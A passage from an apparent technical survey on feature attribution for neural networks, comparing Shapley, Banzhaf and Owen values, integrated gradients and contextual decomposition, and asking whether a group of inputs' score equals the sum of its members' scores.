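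*Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) gives numerical examples of gains and losses that agree with the formula. In one, any single player is worth 1, any two 3, any three 6, and all four 9. Each player's Shapley value is 9/4. If two of them merge, their joint value rises from 9/2 to 14/3, a gain of 1/6. The interaction of all four players is 9 − 4 − 6 = −1, since the four players contribute 4 individually, the six pairs contribute 6, and the triples contribute nothing. With k = 2 and r = 2, the formula multiplies −1 by 1/6.

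The Shapley value is always neutral to one kind of merger, which Besner (2021) considers in *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value*. When two players who have no interaction in common merge, everyone else's Shapley value stays the same, and the pair receives the sum of its old values. In the formula, k is never more than 1 in this case. Besner proves that the Shapley value is the only complete rule with this property that also keeps a player's payoff the same when someone with whom the player has no interaction leaves the game.

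Pieces of the same word are unlikely to meet Besner's condition in a neural network, because the network usually has to combine them to recognize the word. So mergers that make sense to a reader are often ones that can change Shapley values.

### Neutrality for pairs leads to the Banzhaf value

One could look for a different rule that is neutral to mergers. For mergers of two players, this requirement is called 2-efficiency, or group additivity for pairs. Casajus and Takeng (2024) set out two theorems about it in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*.

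Lehrer proved the earlier result in 1988. It shows that the Banzhaf value is the only rule that satisfies 2-efficiency and, in a two-player game, gives each player what he or she is worth alone plus half of the players' interaction.

The three-input AND shows why. Merging any two of its inputs leaves a game with two units that produce 1 only together, so each unit receives 1/2. By 2-efficiency, every pair must also have received 1/2 before the merger:

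φ(1) + φ(2) = φ(1) + φ(3) = φ(2) + φ(3) = 1/2.

The only solution is 1/4 for each input, which is the Banzhaf value.

The argument extends to larger games. Once the payoffs in all games with n − 1 players are known, 2-efficiency fixes the sum for every pair in a game with n players. With three or more players, these sums determine each player's payoff, since

φ(1) = ½ · ([φ(1) + φ(2)] + [φ(1) + φ(3)] − [φ(2) + φ(3)]).

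So at most one rule can satisfy the conditions. The Banzhaf value satisfies them because it gives each member of T the amount I(T)/2^(|T| − 1). Merging two members reduces |T| by one and doubles this amount, so the merged member gets the sum of what the two received separately.

Casajus (2012), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, replaced Lehrer's condition on two-player games with the dummy-player property, which requires that a player who adds the same amount to every set of other players receive that amount. The Banzhaf value is again the only rule that satisfies the conditions. The theorem does not assume that players with identical effects receive equal payoffs.

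It is hard to justify dropping the dummy-player property in attribution. If a word always adds 0.2 to a sentiment score, whatever the rest of the review contains, giving it any share other than 0.2 would need a special justification. But the only rule that has this property and is neutral to mergers of two inputs is the Banzhaf value, which is not complete.

### No complete rule is neutral to every merger

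An analyst who insists on completeness might drop the dummy-player property and ask only that the rule treat all players alike, so that their payoffs depend on what they contribute and not on their names. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no complete rule of this kind is neutral to all merging and splitting. Their proof uses a game with three players:

| Players present | Worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
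| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 |

Suppose a neutral rule exists. Merging players 1 and 2 gives a game with two units, which are worth 4 and 2 alone and 6 together. Merging two of three identical players who are worth 2 each and gain nothing by cooperating gives the same game. A rule that treats identical players alike gives each of them 2, so two of them receive 4 in total, and by neutrality they still receive 4 after merging. The merged unit of players 1 and 2 must therefore also receive 4. By neutrality, players 1 and 2 receive the same total in the original game. Since they have the same effects, each gets 2, which leaves 2 for player 3.

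If players 2 and 3 merge instead, the merged unit is worth 3 alone, player 1 is worth 1 alone, and together they are worth 6. The same game arises when three of four identical players merge, if any one of the four is worth 1, any two are worth 2, any three are worth 3, and all four are worth 6. Each of these four players must receive 6/4 = 1.5, so the three that merge receive 4.5. By neutrality, players 2 and 3 must also receive 4.5 between them. But they received 2 each in the original game, or 4 in total, so the rule cannot exist.

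The Shapley value gives each of the three original players 2, and any two of them still receive 4 in total if they merge. This neutrality fails in the game with four identical players, where three of them receive 4.5 in total when separate but only 4 as a unit.

Knudsen and Østerdal's condition that a rule treat players alike also applies to merged units. A unit that stands for three players must receive the same amount as a single player with the same effects. This excludes the consistent rule that gives k·h/m to a group of k out of m inputs, since that rule depends on group size. Letting the rule use group sizes might therefore seem to avoid the result.

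### What a consistent rule can use

Suppose a rule is complete and partition independent, and computes its shares only from the merged game. Even if the rule can use the name and size of every group and treat groups differently, its shares can depend only on the total output when there are three or more inputs. The derivation for three inputs, with a baseline output of 0, is as follows.

1. By partition independence, input 1 has the same share in every partition that contains it as a separate group. The analyst can therefore compute this share with inputs 2 and 3 merged.
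2. That merged game contains only three numbers apart from the baseline: v({1}), v({2,3}) and the total output v(N). The share of input 1 must be some function of them, F₁(v({1}), v({2,3}), v(N)).
3. In the same way, the share of input 2 is F₂(v({2}), v({1,3}), v(N)), and the share of input 3 is F₃(v({3}), v({1,2}), v(N)).
4. By completeness, F₁ + F₂ + F₃ = v(N).
5. Now consider a second network with different values of v({1}) and v({2,3}) but the same masked outputs otherwise. The shares of inputs 2 and 3 do not use the two changed numbers, so they stay the same. The total also stays the same, so the share of input 1 cannot change either.
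6. F₁ therefore depends only on v(N), and the same reasoning applies to F₂ and F₃.

With more than two inputs, each input's share can depend only on the output with that input alone, the output with everything else, and the total. The first two numbers appear in no other input's share, so if changing them changed this share while the total stayed fixed, the shares would no longer sum to the total. Each share therefore depends only on the total. A complete, partition-independent rule is also group additive, so a larger group's share is the sum of its members' shares and also depends only on the total.

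With two inputs, step 5 fails because v({2}) is both the output with input 2 alone and the output with everything except input 1. Both shares can depend on it, and a change in one share can offset a change in the other. This is how the Shapley value can respond to the network's behavior in a game with two units and still be complete.

The derivation assumes that the rule must work for every possible table of masked outputs. This is fair for neural networks, because a large enough network can represent any such table.

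A rule of this kind is useless as an explanation. The networks f = x₁ and f = x₃ both output 1 when all inputs are present, so the rule must give input 1 the same share in both, although input 1 determines the output of the first network and has no effect on the second. If the rule is also additive over models and continuous, each input receives the same percentage of every network's output, and the analyst must choose that percentage without looking at the network.

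*Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) shows that no rule satisfies completeness, neutrality to collusion and the null-player property, under which a player with no effect receives nothing. The two networks also give a quick proof of this theorem. In f = x₁, inputs 2 and 3 have no effect, so input 1 must receive 1. In f = x₃, input 1 must receive 0. A complete and neutral rule that uses only the merged game cannot assign both values to input 1.

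Methods that are both complete and consistent usually use information beyond the merged game. The linear decomposition uses the matrices inside the frozen network. Integrated gradients, discussed in a later section, uses the network's gradients at points between the baseline and the input. Adding up Shapley values for tokens requires the masked outputs for all sets of tokens, including sets that contain only some of a word's tokens.

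| Premise given up | Examples |
|---|---|
| The rule sees only the merged game | linear decomposition, integrated gradients, sums of token-level Shapley values |
| Completeness | Banzhaf value, leave-one-out |
| Partition independence | Shapley value of the merged game |
| Shares respond to more than the total output | equal shares |
| Any inputs may form a group | rules for trees |

*Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM (2023)* describes the same choice for scores based on Shapley values. Either a group's score is the sum of its members' scores, or the scores of other inputs can change with the grouping. The paper objects to both, and its objection to the sum is that it adds no information about what the members do together.

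The last row of the table refers to a less familiar way to make the three properties compatible, which is to let players cooperate only along the links of a network without cycles. Van den Brink shows that this restriction is sufficient. Park and Ju (2016) prove that, for a connected network, the properties are compatible exactly when the network is a tree.

The words of a sentence form a tree if each word has links only to its neighbors and groups must consist of adjacent words. One suitable rule adds the words one at a time, from last to first, and gives each word the resulting change in output. For adjacent words, these changes add up to the change from adding the whole group at once, so grouping makes no difference. But for the AND, this rule gives the whole output to input 1, which is added last. Starting at the other end would give the whole output to input 3. Averaging the two results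 would avoid favoring one end, but input 2 would still get nothing, although the output requires it as much as the other two.

### The Owen value

The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, makes the scores of single inputs agree with one partition that the analyst fixes in advance, for example the words of a text. Naudot and colleagues describe this as applying the Shapley value in two stages, between the groups and within them.

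Suppose the inputs are unmasked one at a time, with the groups in random order and the members of each group kept together, in random order among themselves. An input's Owen value is the average change in output when it is unmasked. The Shapley value also averages over orders in which an outside input comes between two members of the same group.

For interactions, the two stages amount to two equal divisions. The rule first divides I(T) equally among the groups that have members in T. It then divides each group's part equally among those members:

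ω(i) = Σ I(T) / (G · K), summed over all sets T that contain i,

where G is the number of groups with members in T, and K is the number of members of T in the group of i.

With the partition {1,2}, {3}, the AND's single interaction involves two groups, so each group receives 1/2. Input 3 keeps its group's 1/2, while inputs 1 and 2 receive 1/4 each. The word's total is now 1/2, which equals its Shapley value in the merged game. The two values agree for every network and every group in the chosen partition, because the second stage only divides what the group received in the first.

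This lets an analyst show how much each word and each of its tokens contributed without the two levels contradicting each other. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models (2023)* recommends the Owen value for this reason when a model stores one variable in several columns, and describes simply adding the columns' Shapley values as a common misconception.

The scores still depend on the partition. Input 3 of the AND has an Owen value of 1/2 if inputs 1 and 2 form a word, and 1/3 if every input is its own group. When inputs 1 and 2 form a word, inputs 1 and 3 receive 1/4 and 1/2, even though they have the same effect on the network. Naudot and colleagues accordingly list the Owen value as failing the condition that players with identical effects receive equal payoffs.

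The agreement also holds only for groups in the chosen partition. Consider an AND of four inputs in which inputs 1 and 2 form a word. The word, input 3 and input 4 each receive 1/3. If the analyst later wants a score for a phrase made up of the word and input 3, adding the Owen values gives 2/3, but treating the phrase and input 4 as two units gives each 1/2. This difference of 1/6 is the same size as the one the Owen value removed for the word.

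A nested partition can also close this gap. Naudot and colleagues define a version of the Owen value in which the players are groups that belong to larger groups. In the example, the phrase then receives 1/2, which is split equally between the word and input 3. However, treating the phrase as a unit lowers the word's share from 1/3 to 1/4.

### Categorical variables in several columns

The best measurements of the gap come from categorical variables, such as a person's marital status. Many models cannot use such a variable directly, so programmers convert it into columns of zeros and ones. One-hot encoding uses a column for each category. Dummy encoding drops one of these columns and represents its category with zeros in all the others.

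Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, criticize the common practice of adding up the Shapley values of the columns that encode a categorical variable. They note that TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models made of decision trees, offered no other way to score such variables. They prove that scoring the columns together as one group gives the Shapley value of the original variable, while adding up their separate values generally does not. They argue that the encoding should not affect the explanation because it is a technical detail.

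A small example supports their argument. Suppose a model uses a number x and a region that can be A, B or C. One-hot encoding turns the region into columns a, b and c. Consider two models:

f = x · a,

g = x · a · (1 − b).

Every real record has a 1 in exactly one of the three columns, so b is 0 whenever a is 1, and the models always agree on real records. Suppose an analyst explains a record with x = 1 and region A, using a baseline with x = 0 and region B. The output of f is 1 only if both x and column a have their actual values, so each receives 1/2. The output of g is 1 only if column b also has its actual value, so each of the three inputs receives 1/3. The region's share under g is the sum for columns a and b, which is 2/3.

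The sums differ only because masking single columns creates impossible records, such as one in both region A and region B. Masking the columns together avoids such records, and the region's direct score is 1/2 for both models.

Amoukou and colleagues average over the values that the masked variables are likely to have given the known ones, rather than using a fixed baseline. In a simulated model with three numerical variables and one categorical variable, they compared the sum of the scores of the categorical variable's encoded columns with the score computed directly for the columns as a group. Across 1,000 observations, the differences were almost always large, and they were larger with dummy encoding than with one-hot encoding. For one observation shown in detail, the sign of the categorical variable's score depended on the encoding. The scores of the numerical variables also changed,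 as completeness requires.

They also trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on US census data. The forest used four categorical variables (marital status, type of employer, race and education) and was 86 percent accurate. Across 5,000 people, replacing sums with direct scores changed the ranking of the variables in 10 percent of cases. When importance was averaged, education appeared important with sums but unimportant with direct scores.

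A change in one ranking out of ten matters if the explanations go to individuals, such as applicants who want to know why a model rejected them. But the figure does not measure how much the scores differed, and a ranking of only four variables can stay the same while the scores change considerably. Amoukou and colleagues also caution that the difference may be larger or smaller on other data.

### Numerical features in groups

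Jullum and colleagues compared the two kinds of score in simulations with ten numerical features divided into three or five groups. They varied the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.9 and measured the average absolute difference between the scores on 100 test cases.

With a linear model, the difference grew as the correlation increased. Adding products of two features from different groups had no visible effect. Both findings fit the gap formula. A product of two features is a two-way interaction, which cannot cause a gap. Correlation can cause one even if the model only adds up its features, because Jullum and colleagues use the known features to predict the missing ones. How much one feature improves these predictions depends on which others are known, and this produces interactions among three or more features.

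The differences were also larger with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest that having more features per group adds variance to the sums. Another explanation, based on the formula, is that the fraction multiplying an interaction grows with the number of its members inside the group when the number outside is fixed.

Jullum and colleagues also found that the two scores differed considerably in a nonlinear model with terms such as x₁·x₅², even when the features were uncorrelated. Each of these terms involves only two features, so the exact scores should agree. The difference may come from estimation error, since they calculated each average from 1,000 random samples, but they do not investigate this. Their results are therefore better evidence about correlated features than about nonlinear models.

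### Words and modalities

For language models, adding up token scores remains common. *Explaining News Bias Detection (2025)* compares models that detect biased news, and computes each word's score by summing the SHAP values of its tokens. The tokens are first grouped into words using the tokenizer's markers for the start of a word. These sums may differ from the SHAP values computed with each word as a single input.

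The gap formula limits how far apart the two can be. For a word of two tokens, the fraction is at most 1/6, so the difference is at most one sixth of the combined absolute size of the interactions that link both tokens to something else in the text. This limit applies only if the analyst keeps the tokens of all other words separate. The difference could still be noticeable for a word whose tokens mean little apart, because these interactions could account for most of the word's effect.

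Larger gaps are possible for modalities, the kinds of input to a model that combines text with images or video. A modality can include hundreds of inputs. Pollard and Wray used up to 180 frames per video. Their two measures put the video's share at 0.09 and 0.31 for the model FrozenBiLM on the EgoSchema dataset. But both measures start from the Shapley values of single frames and words, so neither share is the video's direct value in the merged game.

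The value computed for a group as a unit could be quite different from the sum of its members' values. If an answer depended on nine video frames and one word of the question together, the frames' values would sum to 9/10, but the video as a unit would receive 1/2.

Checking this would take only eight runs of the model per question. With the video, the question and the answer options as three units, the merged game has eight masked outputs, which are enough to compute the direct scores exactly. Pollard and Wray had to estimate their frame and word scores by random sampling, because even ten frames and ten words together have more than a million subsets.

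## Integrated gradients and other path methods

Masking methods compare the network's outputs when each group is either present or absent. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, also uses the network's behavior between these extremes. It moves all the inputs gradually from the baseline to their actual values and records how much each input's movement changes the output. The resulting shares are complete, group additive and partition independent even when the network is nonlinear.

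### Moving every input at the same rate

Let x′ be the baseline and x the actual input. At stage α, which runs from 0 to 1, every input has covered the fraction α of its distance, so the network receives x′ + α(x − x′). These points form a straight line. The share of input i is

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα,

where the integral runs along the line from α = 0 to α = 1. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when only input i moves, so multiplying it by the input's movement gives the input's contribution at that stage. The contributions of all inputs make up the whole change in output at every stage. Over the full line they sum to f(x) − f(x′), which is completeness.

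The gradient at the end of the line can miss an input's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = 1 − relu(1 − x), with x moving from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x moves from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, although x caused the entire change. The integral includes the earlier rise and gives x a share of 1.

For the three-input AND, f = x₁·x₂·x₃, all three inputs equal α at stage α. The derivative with respect to input 1 is x₂·x₃ = α², and its integral is 1/3. Each input therefore gets 1/3, which is also its Shapley value.

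A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking that the shares add up to the change in output, and adding points if they do not.

### Why group shares add up

A token enters a transformer as a vector, so its share is already a sum over hundreds of coordinates. The share of a larger block of coordinates is

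IG(g) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, summed over all coordinates i in g.

If two groups have no coordinates in common, the sum over their union equals the sum over one group plus the sum over the other. None of the terms depends on how the inputs are partitioned.

This could look like additivity by convention, so it is worth scoring the group directly. Give each group g a single dial t(g) that moves all its inputs together, from their baseline values at 0 to their actual values at 1. The output is then a function F of the dials, and the analyst can apply integrated gradients to F. The chain rule gives the first line below, and integrating it gives the second:

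∂F/∂t(g) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, summed over all i in g,

IG(t(g)) = Σ IG(i), summed over all i in g.

The second line holds because setting every dial to α puts the network at the same point on the line under every partition.

If inputs 1 and 2 of the AND form a word with dial s, and input 3 has dial t, the output is s²·t. On the line s = t = α, its derivatives are 2st = 2α² and s² = α². Integrating them from 0 to 1 gives 2/3 to the word, while input 3 still gets 1/3. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each because it uses only dial settings of 0 and 1, where s²·t and s·t are equal. The exponent, which shows that the word contains two inputs, affects the output only at settings in between. Integrated gradients uses those settings, so the impossibility results for rules that use only the merged game don't apply to it.

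Exact integrated gradients is thus consistent even for nonlinear functions, although Yang and colleagues counted it among the methods that may not be. The proof requires only that the derivatives exist at almost every point on the line and obey the chain rule there. (They can fail to exist for a function such as min(x₁, x₂) if both inputs stay equal along the whole line.) Replacing the integral with a sum also preserves consistency, provided that the analyst uses the same points for every partition. The total may then be slightly off, but a group's share still equals the sum of its members' shares. Taking absolute values before adding, or changing the baseline with the partition, would break consistency.

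### Which paths preserve the shares

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the general family path methods. If the inputs follow some path as α goes from 0 to 1, the share of input i is

∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ · (dxᵢ/dα) dα,

the sum of its gradient times its own movement at each stage. Every path gives a complete attribution. If the analyst chooses the path without regard to the partition, the shares are also partition independent, because the share of a group is a sum of terms that do not depend on how the other inputs are grouped. If the path changes with the partition, there is no such guarantee.

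| How the inputs of the AND move | Inputs 1, 2 and 3 separate | Inputs 1 and 2 merged |
|---|---|---|
| All at the same rate | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Input 1 lags behind (x₁ = α², x₂ = x₃ = α) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| One unit after another, averaged over all orders | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The last row is the Shapley value, which averages over n! paths, one for each order of the n units. Each path changes the units one at a time, taking each from its baseline value to its input value in a single step. In the AND, the unit that changes last is credited with the whole output. Input 3 is last in two of the six orders, so its share is 1/3. Merging inputs 1 and 2 rules out the two orders in which input 3 changes between them. Input 3 is last in two of the remaining four, so its share rises to 1/2.

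A fixed path need not be straight, as the second row shows. But when a single variable controls each group, two inputs in the same group must, at every point on the path, have covered the same fraction of the distance from baseline to actual value. If any two inputs may be grouped together, this must hold for every pair, and only the straight line satisfies that.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even when no inputs are merged. Take min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of 0 for both inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients gives it the entire output of 1. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

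### Pricing goods with a joint cost

Economists already knew this formula as Aumann-Shapley pricing, after a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. A firm makes several goods at a joint cost C(a), where a lists the quantities, and wants prices that recover this cost. The Aumann-Shapley price of a good is its average marginal cost (the extra cost per unit of making slightly more of it) as the output of all goods grows in proportion from zero to a. Multiplying the price by the quantity gives the good's share of the cost, which is its integrated gradient with a baseline of zero.

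Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, trace the practical use of these prices to a proposal by Billera, Heath and Raanan for telephone billing, which Cornell University adopted for its internal calls. Billera and Heath, and independently Mirman and Tauman, then proved that no other prices satisfy five conditions:

- Changing the units of measurement, say from kilograms to tons, changes the price only by the conversion factor.
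- Goods with the same effect on cost, such as red and blue cars, have the same price.
- If the cost is a sum of two parts, such as labor and materials, the price is the sum of the prices for each part.
- If making more never lowers the cost, no price is negative.
- Revenue equals total cost.

The cost x₁·x₂ shows how these conditions determine the shares. One can write it as

½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½x₁² − ½x₂².

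In the first term the goods have the same effect, so they have the same price, and good 1 pays ½a₁(a₁ + a₂). Subtracting the ½a₁² that it pays for the second term leaves ½a₁a₂, half the cost. Samet and Tauman use the facts that every polynomial is a linear combination of powers of sums like these and that polynomials approximate any smooth cost function.

They also show that the first four conditions alone allow any weighted average of marginal costs along the line, up to a constant factor. Putting all the weight at the end gives ordinary marginal-cost prices, which correspond to multiplying the gradient by the input. The proof with dials works for any weights, so gradient times input is also additive and partition independent. But it is not complete. For the AND, it gives 1 to each input and 2 to the pair, a total of 3. Only equal weights along the line make revenue match cost for every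 cost function.

Samet and Tauman state a form of group additivity, which they call "aggregation". If a firm sells a bundle containing one unit of each of two goods, the price of the bundle should be the sum of the goods' prices. The number of bundles is the dial here, since it sets the quantity of both goods.

### Sprumont's theorem on merging

When goods come in whole units, there is no continuous line to follow, so the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley method treats every unit as a separate player, computes the Shapley value, and charges each customer the sum for their units. Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, proved that this is the only method that satisfies three conditions. Two of them, additivity and Dummy, are Shapley's conditions on sums of games and on players with no effect. The third, No Merging or Splitting, requires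 that customers never profit from combining their demands or dividing them up.

Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, give a formal version of the last condition, adapted to a model in which customers can also contribute technology. A customer i splits into a set of new customers I if:

1. The members of I replace i, and all other customers remain.
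2. Each member of I demands at least one unit, their demands sum to i's original demand, and nobody else's demand changes.
3. The new cost depends on the demands of I only through their sum.

Merging is the reverse. In the stricter form of the condition, the members of I must pay the same total that i paid, and everyone else's payment must stay the same.

The AND fits this definition. Suppose that customers 1 and 2 each want one unit of good A, customer 3 wants one unit of good B, and the firm incurs a cost of 1 only if it makes all three units. Each unit costs 1/3. If customers 1 and 2 merge into one customer who wants two units, there are still three units, so the merged customer pays 2/3.

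The requirement about everyone else's payment matters because a split can change what others pay even when the customer who splits pays the same total. In an example by Bahel and Trudeau, customer 1 pays 4 whether or not it splits, but the split lowers customer 2's payment from 2 to 1 and raises customer 3's from −1 to 0, so customer 2 could pay customer 1 to split. Group additivity and completeness together rule out such shifts when any groups may merge, but that proof does not apply when only interchangeable demands may merge.

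The restriction to interchangeable demands is also the main obstacle to applying Sprumont's theorem to neural networks. The tokens "j" and "ung" are not two units of the same good, and a network will usually respond differently to each alone. The third condition of the definition then fails, so the theorem does not show that only one method handles the merger correctly. Sprumont extends the result to customers who buy bundles of different goods, which is closer to a word made of different tokens. Integrated gradients does not require the inputs to be interchangeable, since the chain rule covers any group.

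The idea of fixing the smallest units, computing their shares and adding these up does carry over. If every input is one unit that is either present or absent, Sprumont's method reduces to adding up token-level Shapley values. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, show that with one unit per customer, additivity, Dummy and nonnegative shares allow any weighting of the orders in which customers arrive. Adding No Merging or Splitting, which links such problems to ones with larger demands, leaves only equal weights. Albizuri, Díez and Sarachu (2014), in *Monotonicity and the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing method in the discrete case*, later characterized the same method by this condition and a monotonicity requirement.

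### Objections to the straight line

Critics often object that the points on the line are unlike real data. A word embedding halfway to zero usually corresponds to no word, yet the network's behavior there can affect the shares. For example, the function x₁²·x₂·x₃ has the same masked outputs as the AND, but integrated gradients gives its inputs 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Masking methods have a similar problem, since an input that mixes actual and baseline values can also be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues make this objection to the Shapley value.

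Using only the function that the network computes also has the benefit that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. For example, the networks relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and relu(relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 1) agree whenever all inputs lie between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to each input in both networks, whereas the signed rule for sharing out biases gave the inputs different shares in each.

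The shares also depend on the baseline, and no baseline is right for every question. With a baseline of (0, 0, 1), input 3 of the AND doesn't change along the path, so it gets 0 and the other inputs get 1/2 each. For the same reason, a black pixel gets no credit when the baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and carries no signal. A low output alone is not enough, because an imperceptible change to a picture can make the network fail to recognize it. Expected gradients averages the shares over many baselines, which preserves group additivity if the analyst uses the same baselines for every partition.

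Other methods replace the straight line with a different path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) does this and notes that any path preserves completeness, though some paths may treat symmetric inputs differently. Other variants follow the network's gradient or avoid regions where steep gradients may add noise. A path that depends on the network can still give shares that don't depend on the partition, as long as the program computes the path once, from the individual inputs.

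Recomputing the path for groups can change the shares. Suppose a program always moves the input or group with the smallest gradient first, and the network computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + x₁·x₃, with all inputs going from 0 to 1. Inputs 1 and 2 start with gradients of 2, so they move before input 3, which then gets 4 (3 from its own term and 1 from the interaction). If inputs 1 and 2 are merged, their joint gradient is 4, so input 3 moves first and gets 3.

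Researchers also dispute whether the straight line is the only defensible path. Sundararajan and colleagues cited a theorem that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and a condition that irrelevant inputs get zero attribution. They added that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric inputs alike. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a counterexample to a version of the first claim that allows only averages of monotone paths, along which each input only increases or only decreases. For x₁·x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), the path through (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives shares of 1 and −1. This path method meets all four conditions, but no monotone path between these points can produce a negative share for this function.

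*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows that some paths other than the straight line also treat symmetric inputs alike, although it finds no reason to prefer them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes integrated gradients unique again among monotone path methods by adding a condition similar to the economists' rule about units of measurement. Group additivity holds for every fixed path, so neither result affects it.

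### Credit that follows a causal graph

Inputs often influence one another. A gene may affect a prediction only by regulating a second gene, and integrated gradients then credits the second gene. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) passes this credit back to the cause. The analyst supplies a causal graph without cycles and trains a surrogate model to predict each input from its direct causes. The inputs still move along the straight line, but the method divides each input's movement into a part that its causes explain and a part that they don't. It assigns credit for the first part to the causes and for the second to the input itself.

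On simulated data with 100 to 1,000 inputs, the method ranked the inputs that have no causes of their own in almost exactly the order of their true causal effects. In simulated gene data, it also ranked known regulators higher than ordinary integrated gradients did. Both tests evaluated rankings of single inputs, not the shares given to groups.

A chain of three inputs illustrates the effect of merging. Suppose that input 1 causes input 2, which causes input 3, and that each effect is an exact copy of its cause. The network outputs x₃, and all inputs go from 0 to 1. The one-hop version of the method passes credit back one step, and the two-hop version passes it back up to two.

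| Method | Inputs 1, 2 and 3 separate | Input 1, then 2 and 3 merged |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Causal, one hop | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Causal, two hops | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

With one hop, merging inputs 2 and 3 raises input 1's share from 0 to 1, although the path passes through exactly the same points. A fixed path therefore does not guarantee partition independence if the method credits inputs for movements other than their own. With two hops, this merger does not change input 1's share, but in a chain of four inputs, merging the last two shifts the credit from input 2 to input 1. Michiels and colleagues give a formula for any number of hops, but their software supports at most two.

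Tracing every chain to its beginning removes this problem when the surrogates are linear and the merged surrogate is derived from the original ones. If an analyst trains a new, nonlinear surrogate for the merged unit, its slopes may differ from those of the original chain, and the shares can change again. Some mergers are impossible. Joining inputs 1 and 3, for example, would make the merged unit both a cause and an effect of input 2, and the method does not allow such cycles. The analyst can still add up the shares from the original graph, but has no direct score for the merged unit to compare with the sum.

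## Whether a group's contribution should equal the sum of its members'

So far, group additivity has counted in a method's favor. Some researchers who study language models consider it a fault. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A phrase can have a meaning that none of its words has. "Not good" is negative, although "good" is positive and "not" is neither.
2. An attribution should report what the model computes from the phrase.
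3. A phrase's score must therefore be free to differ from the sum of its words' scores.

The claim about "not good" concerns language, so the argument also needs evidence that models combine words this way. The demand to report "what the model computes from the phrase" is ambiguous, because it could mean the effect of the phrase alone, the change in the output from removing the phrase, or the phrase's share of the output.

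A small network shows the difference. Let x₁ stand for "not", x₂ for "good" and x₃ for "funny", with a neutral value of 0 and an actual value of 1:

f = x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂ + x₃.

"Good" and "funny" each add 1 to the output, "not" adds nothing by itself, and having both "not" and "good" subtracts 2. With all three words present, the output is 0.

| Score | "not" | "good" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
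| Effect alone, v(S) − v(∅) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Effect of removal, v(N) − v(N without S) | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley value | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All three scores give −1 to the phrase, because it doesn't interact with "funny". Additive shares can therefore score a negated phrase correctly. But they cannot also show that "good" is positive by itself, because if "not" scored 0 and "good" scored 1, the phrase would have to score 1. The critics want one explanation to show both the positive word and the negative phrase.

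### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced contextual decomposition for this purpose in *Beyond Word Importance*. They designed it for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which were standard for text before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a memory. At each step it computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplies the old memory by one gate and the new information by another. Words interact mainly through these multiplications.

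For a chosen phrase, the method splits each hidden state into two parts,

h = β + γ,

where β comes from the phrase alone and γ involves at least something else. It updates the two parts at every step:

- For an activation function, it credits each incoming term with its Shapley value, which is cheap to compute because there are at most four terms.
- For a product, it multiplies out the terms. Products of phrase terms go to β, as do products of a phrase term and a bias. Everything else goes to γ, including products of a phrase term and a term from the rest of the sentence.
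- It leaves the last gate, which controls the output, in one piece and multiplies both parts by it. Splitting this gate did not improve the results.

The phrase's score is the final β multiplied by the classifier's weights.

Suppose that word 1 contributes 0.5 to a gate and the rest of the sentence contributes 0.2, while word 2 contributes 0.4 to the new information and the rest contributes 0.1. The gate times the new information is 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.35. Scored as a phrase, words 1 and 2 get 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2. Scored separately, each word gets 0, because each contributes to only one of the factors. The rest of the sentence, also scored as a phrase, gets 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02. The two phrase scores sum to 0.22 instead of 0.35, because neither includes the mixed products 0.5 · 0.1 and 0.2 · 0.4.

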